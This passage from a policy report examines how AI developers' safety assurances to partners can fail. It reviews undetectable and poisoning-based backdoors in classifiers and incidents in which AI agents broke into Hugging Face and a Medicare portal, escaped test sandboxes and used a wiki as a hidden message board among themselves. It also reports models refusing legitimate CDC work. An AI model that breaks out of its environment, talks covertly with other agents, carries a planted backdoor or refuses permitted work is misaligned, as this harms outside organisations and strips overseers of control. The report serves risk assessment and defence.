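This method works for any classifier, but the proof covers only testers who send inputs and look at outputs. Somebody who can examine the model's internal structure might notice the extra check. The second method hides the flaw even from a tester who has the weights and all the training data. The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The tester could tell the result from an honestly trained model only by solving mathematical problems that researchers believe are beyond any practical computer. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, while the networks in modern filters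 have many layers.

The result is more relevant to filters than to language models, because a filter is a classifier. A developer with a key to its own filter could, in principle, get any request past it while every red team and auditor reported excellent results. The proofs aren't evidence that any developer has done this, and applying them to text would take further work, because they cover numerical inputs that can be changed very slightly. It would also be much easier for a developer to turn its filter off for a particular customer than to hide a signature in it. The result matters more for a partner that runs the filter itself and got the weights from a company it doesn't trust.

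### Removing a flaw without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several defences in the 2022 paper. The trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure and used random numbers that it did not choose alone. This suits a customer that designs the training and hires somebody only for computing power, but most partners buy a model because they couldn't design the training themselves. The customer could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the flaw, but the team shows that the signature-based flaw can survive this. The customer could also add random noise to every input to spoil the signature, but this works only if it knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be, and too much noise makes the model useless.

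Two years later, some of the same researchers found that a customer can sometimes remove a flaw without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on random self-reducibility, in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. For example, if the answer is always proportional to the input, a customer who wants the answer for 7 can pick a random number, say 52, query the model on 59 (7 plus 52) and on 52, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives the 7, so an attacker who prepared a special input has no way to deliver it. These methods need no access to the model's weights.

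The defence depends on the structure of the true answers, which the attacker can't change. A proportional quantity has a suitable structure, but the question of whether a message expresses a wish to die seems unlikely to have one. A mental-health firm should therefore probably not expect this kind of guarantee for its filter.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more encouraging answer for flaws that enter through training data. An attacker may be able to add labelled examples that teach a model to misbehave whenever a hidden pattern appears. Kaneko argues that training which teaches the model this pattern is also a method for learning the pattern from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover it. If the pattern is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn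 it either, and the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret pattern was learnable, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the pattern came from a problem that cryptographers consider hard, neither did better than chance.

The defender in this argument has full access to the model and already has many inputs labelled as triggering the flaw. Partners seldom have either. An auditor with the weights might collect examples after an incident, but an attacker who uses the trigger sparingly will leave few. Kaneko's result also does not defeat the earlier constructions, because they use the random numbers of training or the weights themselves, not the labels in the data. A developer controls both of those when it trains its own filter. The result should therefore reassure a partner that worries about outsiders contaminating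 the training data more than one that worries about the developer.

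## Changes and incidents after the promise is made

A hospital may use an AI system for years after a test or audit. A developer's assurance about the system can be true when the developer gives it and false a few months later. How long it stays true depends on its validity conditions, which are the facts that must hold for the earlier test or audit result to still apply. For example, a measured failure rate for a self-harm filter applies only if the filter's threshold has not changed since the test.

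### How a true assurance becomes false

| What changes | Who usually knows first | Condition that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version replaces the old one | The developer | The weights are the ones the tester examined |
| Somebody edits the system prompt or a filter | Whoever made the edit: developer, cloud company or partner | The instructions and thresholds are those of the test |
| A fault appears in the software that serves the model | Users who get strange answers | The model runs as it did in the test |
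| The partner fine-tunes the model | The partner | The refusal training is intact |
| Somebody connects new tools or networks | Whoever connects them, usually the partner | The agent can reach only what it could reach in the test |

A model's safety can depend heavily on its system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise computing infrastructure during a hacking test. It reported that the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. This is OpenAI's own figure for one kind of behaviour, and the word "can" suggests a favourable case. A firm that uses the same model with its own instructions and harness may not get the same protection.

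Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusal training, as Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). Williams, Schuett and Anderljung cite that paper in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) and explain why neither the partner nor the developer is well placed to catch the problem. The partner may not know enough about the original model to work out how fine-tuning changed it, and the developer can't predict every change its partners will make.

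Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and a filter catches 90% of the dangerous answers it does give, so 1 in 200 dangerous requests gets a dangerous answer. A mental-health firm then trains the model on its own transcripts, and the refusal rate falls to 80%. Now 1 in 50 gets a dangerous answer, four times as many, although the filter still catches 90%.

New tools can invalidate an assurance even if the model and the filter stay the same. Suppose the firm lets its chatbot send emails. A malicious instruction hidden in a document, which before could at worst make the chatbot write something bad, might now make it send a patient's details to a stranger. A test run without the email connection would not show how often that happens.

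### How long six changes lasted

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of changes that made its products worse. Both concern answer quality rather than safety controls, but they are the closest evidence on how long such a change can last. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in how the company served its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to its coding tool and two related products.

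| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and errors appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler bug made the model drop its most likely next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | About 10 and 18 |
| The coding tool reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
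| The coding tool kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August 2025, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share was smaller on the cloud companies' services, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults that summer did not affect those services. But Bedrock customers waited longest for the repair, which reached them by 18 September, two weeks after Anthropic first deployed it.

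Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones and did not investigate until late in the month. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted a 9 September notice to customers that gave dates for two of the faults, the older of which had begun five weeks earlier. Three days later, Anthropic added another affected model to *Model output quality* (2025), the log of notices on its status page.

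Anthropic's own tests had missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the answer right. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, so the engineers often couldn't look at the answers that had gone wrong. A partner that insists on strict privacy can expect the developer to take longer to resolve faults like these.

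The compiler bug shows how a repair can cause trouble. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for an earlier error. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause of that error, and the removal exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had hidden. Littlewood and Strigini had this kind of case in mind when they questioned whether evidence gathered before a repair still applies after it.

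The three changes in 2026 were smaller. In the first, Anthropic reduced its coding assistant's default amount of reasoning to make it respond faster, and told users so in the product. The last was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. None of the three changes affected the API, the direct connection that other companies' software uses. A hospital's discharge-summary tool built on the API would therefore have been unaffected, while the hospital's programmers might have noticed that their coding assistant was worse.

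A partner running its own tests could well have missed the misrouting. If 0.18% of requests go to the wrong servers, a test of 300 independent requests has about a 58% chance of containing none of them. Real requests would not have been independent, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go to the same one. Some users were therefore much worse off than the average, while others saw no problem.

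In both years users alerted Anthropic to the problems, so detection depended on people noticing that their answers had become worse. Partners rarely notice dangerous text that gets past a filter, so a fault that weakened a filter could easily last longer than 30 days.

### Keeping an old result valid

The simplest remedy is a fixed version, where the partner names a particular release of the model in its requests and the developer agrees not to replace it with a newer one. This protects the condition about weights but not the others. Sonnet 4 was already in service when the 2025 faults began, and specifying that version would not have kept a customer's requests away from the wrong servers. Filters also sit outside the model, so a developer can change them while the version name stays the same. A partner should also ask for version numbers for the filter and the system prompt.

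Fixed versions also expire, because developers eventually retire old models. The partner then needs enough notice to test the replacement. A full acceptance test of the mental-health firm's chatbot takes about 75 hours of a clinician's time. If the clinician can spare one day a week, the test takes about ten weeks, so 60 days' notice would be too short. The firm might do better to ask for a period when both versions run, with the right to stay on the old one until it has finished its own test.

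Giving advance notice of every change can conflict with safety. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, a developer that waited 30 days to repair its filter would leave all its partners exposed in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to tighten a filter immediately and tell partners the same day, but to give them notice before loosening one. Partners would still need to hear about tightening quickly because it can disrupt legitimate use, as users of Claude Fable 5 found when its new classifier began to flag harmless coding requests.

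After a partner receives notice of a change, it needs a regression test to find out whether the change matters. The test runs the same cases again after the change and compares the results. Suppose the firm knows from long experience that its controls mishandle 1% of test conversations about self-harm. It expects 3 failures in 300 conversations and raises the alarm at 7 or more. If the true rate hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If the rate has risen to 3%, the test will raise the alarm roughly 80% of the time. If it has risen to 2%, the test will do so only about 39% of the time.

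A test of this size finds big changes fairly reliably but will probably miss moderate ones. Running it every month would take 900 hours a year, about half a clinician's working time. The firm could instead run 50 conversations a month and save the full test for a new model version. Fifty would be enough to show that somebody had switched the filter off, but not to show that its failure rate had tripled.

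Audits need a similar rule. An auditor can state in its report that the conclusion expires on a given date, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, the filter or the system prompt. Partners then don't have to guess whether a two-year-old report still applies. With attestation, the conclusion could expire automatically when a hash changes.

Deciding which changes should cancel an audit is difficult. If every bug fix did, the developer would never have a valid audit for long, and partners would learn to ignore cancellations. But if the developer decides which changes are minor, the auditor is relying on the developer's judgement, which can be wrong, as it was when Anthropic's engineers judged the length instruction harmless after weeks of testing. A better rule might keep the audit provisionally valid after small changes, as long as the developer reruns the auditor's tests and sends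 the auditor the results.

### When the developer tells those affected

Unlike a change, which can make an assurance false gradually, an incident shows at once that a control has failed, and partners then need prompt notice. The best-documented cases are from the summer of 2026, when AI agents entered systems without permission. Most of the affected organisations were outsiders rather than customers, so these cases are indirect evidence of how a developer would treat a downstream partner.

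| Incident | When it happened | When the responsible organisation knew | When it gave notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the government | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | Same day |
| OpenAI model exceeds its limits in a UK AI Security Institute test | Test began 25 July | 28 July | 3 August, to OpenAI | 6 days |

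#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent obtained public and non-public data from a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

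OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of its agents' past runs. Almost a month later, it emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42am on 10 September, and the agency's security team didn't deal with it until the following afternoon. The team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

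OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, which Australia might never have discovered without OpenAI's email.

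OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify the relevant parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

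Who receives an incident notice matters nearly as much as how soon it is sent. A bank that wants these notices should give the developer a named contact who is on duty at night, and test once a year that messages reach that person.

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day because it was worried about its own data. For a few days OpenAI was like a downstream partner asking what had happened, until it emerged that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

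A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to login credentials that its agents had collected. When the staff contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, they learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that the two incidents were probably the same. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

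Measured from 20 July, OpenAI's notice was about as fast as anyone could ask. But the company had seen warning signs much earlier:

- In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
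- On 5 July, staff found that somebody had taken over an internal software service with full administrator rights. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The next day, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents. Somebody at OpenAI knew about parts of the problem seven weeks before the company could be said to have known, so a promise to notify partners within, say, 72 hours of discovery is less precise than it sounds. A partner should ask whose knowledge starts the notification period, and whether an unexplained alert is enough to start it.

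OpenAI was much quicker to report a more familiar kind of problem. On 6 July, a day after finding the takeover of its internal service, it reported the underlying software flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. Security teams have reported flaws to vendors for decades, but they had no equivalent routine for a model that misbehaves. OpenAI now plans one, with severity levels and named decision-makers. The plan provides for notifying affected parties only "where appropriate", which is weaker than Kwon's promise of immediate notice.

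#### Customers may hear nothing

OpenAI stated that the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. If that is right, a hospital whose contract required notice only when its own data was at risk would not have been entitled to notice of the incident. The hospital might still care a great deal, because an agent that can get out of OpenAI's test environment may be able to get out of the hospital's. OpenAI argues, however, that the safeguards in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

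By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for such activity, and that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found.

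The three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July also mainly concerned people who had never been its customers. A partner that wants to hear about such events should ask to be notified whenever a control it relies on fails, regardless of who was harmed.

### Developers rely on assurances too

Developers often hire or invite outsiders to test their models, and rely on their assurance that the test environment is sealed. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two cases in which this went wrong.

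Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, ran an exercise in which the models had to break into a simulated target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and one model broke into the real site instead. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and mentioned related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. Meta also attributed an incident of its own to a testing partner's misconfiguration.

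The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It listed which systems the agents were allowed to attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. Of the 19 events it identified as out of bounds, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it and told OpenAI six days later.

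Tester error is a fair explanation of how these incidents started, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds because the developer chose the tester and agreed to switch off some of the model's safeguards for the test. Patients would not be very impressed if a hospital blamed its software firm in the same way. OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and incident notice with its testers. Its own customers would like to settle roughly the same things with OpenAI.

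### How much credit a disclosure deserves

When a developer reports an incident, it admits that a control failed, and the partner should trust that control less. But the report is also some evidence of how the developer handles bad news, which affects how confidently the partner can assume that months without a report were months without an incident.

Let $q$ be the chance that a serious incident happens in a year, and $r$ the chance that the developer finds and reports one if it does. After a year without a report, the chance that there was an incident anyway is

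$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)}$$

Suppose $q$ is 20%. If the developer reports nine incidents in ten, a year with no reports leaves only about a 2% chance of a hidden incident. If it reports three in ten, the chance is about 15%, not much lower than the original 20%.

A disclosure should raise a partner's estimate of $r$ least when the facts would have come out anyway. Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's internal software service in its own investigation, so it would quite possibly have identified OpenAI within days. The Medicare email is better evidence of honesty, because the Australian government had noticed nothing and OpenAI could have stayed silent, though it is also evidence that OpenAI was slow.

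The strongest evidence on the other side is an incident on a German wiki for software developers. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been using the site as a message board and that OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks. Outside researchers published a report on 4 September after finding roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Outside scrutiny may therefore have helped prompt the emails to Australia and to most of the other organisations.

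I still expect partners to do better with a developer that reports late than with one that never reports, and they have some influence over which they get. If customers leave whenever a developer admits a failure, developers will admit fewer failures. A bank could instead write into its terms that concealing an incident is a breach, but that reporting one promptly is not in itself a breach.

An honest developer may also report nothing because it has never searched for incidents, which should worry partners as much as deliberate silence. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it searched billions of old runs, nearly two months after the event. Before relying on a developer's clean record, a partner should ask how far back the developer has searched and what the search could have missed.

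## Who can alter or switch off a deployed model

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the agent was its own and the company had kept searchable records. A developer that wants to catch misuse by a partner's staff, or by someone who has stolen their passwords, needs similar access to what the partner does with the model, and a way to stop the misuse. But a hospital may worry that the developer could use the same access to read patients' notes, change how the model behaves or switch it off during a night shift. The developer can't fully prove its promise never to interfere with an honest partner without giving up some of the powers it needs to keep its promise to stop misuse.

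### Which powers the developer keeps

What a developer can do to a model after delivery depends mostly on who runs it.

| Power | The developer runs the model | A cloud company runs it | The partner runs it on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and outputs | Yes, within its retention terms | Normally no | No |
| Change a filter or system prompt | Yes | Only through the cloud company | No |
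| Replace the model | Yes, unless it has promised a fixed version | Only through the cloud company | Only if the partner installs the replacement |
| Cut off service | Yes | Only through the cloud company | No, though it can stop supplying new models |
| Decide in training what the model refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Claude on Azure belongs in the first column because Anthropic operates it there. When the developer operates the model, a partner has little protection beyond its contract, and the Fable 5 suspension cut off at least one customer suddenly. If a cloud company runs the model, the developer can't alter it or switch it off alone. But the cloud company can change a filter or cut off service itself, so the partner has to trust the cloud company too.

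A developer that cannot reach the network where its model runs keeps only the last power in the table. The biggest dispute so far about control of a deployed model, between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, began with fears about a remote switch but came to be mostly about training.

### From a contract disagreement to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

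In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, objected to any supplier having a veto over its operations.

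Anthropic's proposed procedure for exceptions probably hurt its case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer might have to phone a supplier during an operation.

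On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formally made on 3 March under two laws.

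### The claim about a remote switch

Michael warned in a four-page memo supporting the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat operations. The department repeated this warning in court. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a filing expressing the fear that Anthropic might do so if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed.

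Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a declaration to the California court that once the department has a model on its systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and cannot see the department's prompts. The model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the department test before they approve it for use. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Newsday reported that in April the company told the federal appeals court in Washington the same thing about classified networks.

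Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the department, which controls the networks concerned and had every reason to contradict the declaration, offered no evidence against it. On 17 March Michael had called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". The government could examine the machines and the accusation was useful to its case, so its decision to drop the accusation is good evidence that the accusation was wrong, perhaps better evidence than a short audit by a firm that Anthropic had paid.

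### Why two courts disagreed

After that, the government's case rested on what Anthropic might build into a model before delivery. The two courts reached different results largely because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also cited an email from the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

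On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in the Washington case, upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains it to refuse a task. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic does so with noble intentions. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that training could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access afterwards. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

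The government's argument is serious because a refusal at the wrong moment could cost lives, whatever the developer's motives. The department also can't rely on one tested model forever. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas said at a hearing in May that everyone knew the department would need a different model within three months. The developer can change what the model refuses each time it supplies a new one.

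Refusals also got in the way of legitimate work in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest malice or even negligence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court took a similar incident, presumably the same one, as evidence that the department's fear was reasonable.

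The best argument for Anthropic is that it had stated its two restrictions openly, so the department could have bought from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The department also went on using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which is odd if it expected sabotage. Since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk too.

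### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California court's permanent injunction blocks one designation, and the other remains in force.

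Michael no longer bases the label on remote access. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). RedState's account, however, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permits, so the two sides may disagree about what the terms say.

The dispute also affects software firms that had no part in it. A firm that sells the department a product built on Claude may have to remove Claude from that work. According to Mondaq, this requirement applies only once a contracting officer directs it in writing, and it covers the use of Claude in performing that contract. The firm can usually keep using Claude in its own back office, but it should be ready to document that the two uses are separate.

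### Behaviour trained in before delivery

Ramasamy's declaration is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic will interfere later, but it can't show how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested. Judge Lin observed that the government's record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. That was a reasonable criticism of the record, but testing can miss such biases.

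Unintended refusals are harder to find than those the developer has announced, because the partner doesn't know what to ask about. Suppose the department sends a new model 3,000 realistic requests and gets no refusals. By the 3/p rule, the department can be 95% confident that the refusal rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and an operation involves 500 similar requests, the chance of at least one refusal is about 39%.

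The department would need about 150,000 clean tests to bring this chance below 1%, and it would have to start again with the next model. It could reduce the damage with less effort by making sure a person or another model can take over whenever Claude refuses.

Deliberate sabotage is the hardest case. The government eventually argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and researchers have proved that testing cannot detect some planted flaws, at least in simple classifiers. The same worry applies to every developer. A partner that takes it seriously needs either a reason to trust the developer's motives or a design in which no single model can do much harm.

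An isolated model stays the same until the partner replaces it, so test results from January still apply to the same weights in June.

### What the developer can no longer prevent

Isolation also removes much of the developer's ability to stop misuse. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the department's usage policy as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic can't enforce technically. Anthropic might never know if the department broke the ban on mass surveillance.

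Anthropic therefore fought for two restrictions that it could not police. They still had some value, because a customer may comply with a contract if it expects whistleblowers or courts to expose a breach. But anyone who relied on Anthropic to prevent the restricted uses was depending on the department to obey the contract.

A hospital would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a thief stole a doctor's password and used an isolated model to plan an attack, only the hospital could notice. If someone published a jailbreak, the developer couldn't repair the hospital's filter. The hospital would have to install the repair itself, so it should choose isolation only if it has staff to do this.

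Some proposed laws would require a way to shut models down. In October OpenAI wrote to California's governor in support of requiring "effective shutdown controls", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Miranda Bogen of CDT has called technical kill switches redundant. If a law required developers to be able to stop every copy of their models, they could not offer the isolation that Anthropic described in court. A law that let the partner control the shutdown instead would avoid this conflict.

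### Arrangements a partner can ask for

Under joint approval of updates, neither the developer nor the partner can change the model alone. The department's procedure comes close to this, since Anthropic supplies each new model and the department must approve it. A bank could ask a cloud company for the same arrangement and extend it to filters and system prompts. The main drawback is delay, because the bank must keep running a filter with a known weakness until it has tested the repair. The bank's veto also weakens over time, because an old model falls behind newer ones and the developer eventually retires it.

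Under isolated hosting, the partner or a cloud company runs the model on a network with no connection to the developer. This strongly protects against remote interference, but the partner should check what else crosses the boundary. Error reports sent to the developer still give it some information, and a licence check each morning with the developer's server gives it a way to stop the service.

A partner could also hold the weights itself, or have them held in escrow. In software escrow, a neutral company keeps a copy of a program and releases it to the customer after an agreed event, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. To run an escrowed model, the partner would need the filters, the serving software, enough GPUs and staff who can operate them, as well as the weights. It should rehearse a release before it needs one. Developers have good reason to resist these arrangements, because each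 extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

Escrow may also fail when a government orders the interruption. The order that led to the Fable 5 suspension barred foreign nationals from access wherever they were, so a US escrow agent presumably could not have released the weights to a hospital in Europe. An open-weight model that the hospital has already downloaded and tested is a more practical backup, because no developer can switch it off. It may be less capable, and the hospital will need to provide its own filters.

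A second supplier protects a partner if one company withdraws or falls out with a government. After the department cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, OpenAI agreed to supply it. But the second supplier may have similar restrictions. OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the department prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It is unclear why the department accepted those terms after rejecting Anthropic's. Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge because his company competes with OpenAI.

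An exit period gives a partner time to switch to an alternative. Hegseth allowed the department up to six months to replace Claude, which is enough for a firm that needs ten weeks to test a new model. But the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The government, not the developer, made these decisions, as it did with Fable 5, so an exit period in a contract with Anthropic would not have bound the president.

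### What buyers outside the United States want

Foreign governments also worry that a US supplier may have to obey an order from Washington. The closest documented example involves military software rather than a language model. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Maven, a battlefield analysis system from the American company Palantir. Defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys".

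The newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that nobody has independently checked this claim. Holding the servers determines where the data is stored, but Palantir may still write the updates, and Poland would need a plan if it wanted to leave in the third year. Kosiniak-Kamysz responded to such concerns by saying that no European company offers the same capabilities. France, however, said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier.

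Companies can make similar demands. The large Dutch bank that InfoQ described would not use Claude on Azure because flagged data could reach Anthropic. The bank could insist on a service run by its own staff or a European host, with no connection to the developer. Before signing, it should ask to disconnect a test system from the internet for a week. If the model still works, it does not need daily contact with the developer to keep running, but the test would not detect a licence that expires after 30 days.

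## Contracts, liability and insurance

A bank that wants joint approval of updates or an exit period has to negotiate for it. A partner that doesn't negotiate gets the developer's standard terms, which largely settle who pays if a safety control fails.

### What the clauses do

A warranty is a promise that a product has a stated property, usually with a remedy if it doesn't. Google Cloud gives a conventional warranty for its Premium Software, which customers install on their own systems. Google promises that, for a year after delivery, the software will perform materially as its documentation describes. A customer who reports a fault within 30 days of discovering it gets a repair or replacement, or a refund of prepaid fees if Google thinks neither is commercially reasonable.

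An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider makes a claim against that party. If a novelist sues a software firm over a passage that an AI model copied, and the model's developer has indemnified the firm, the developer pays for the firm's defence and any damages.

A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, however large the loss, so a low cap can make a generous warranty nearly worthless.

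A service-level agreement (SLA) sets a performance standard, usually the share of time that the service is available, and gives the customer a credit when the service falls short. A standard of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A service can meet that standard even if its filter misses every dangerous message, so an ordinary SLA gives a partner no remedy for a broken safety control.

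### What the standard terms cover

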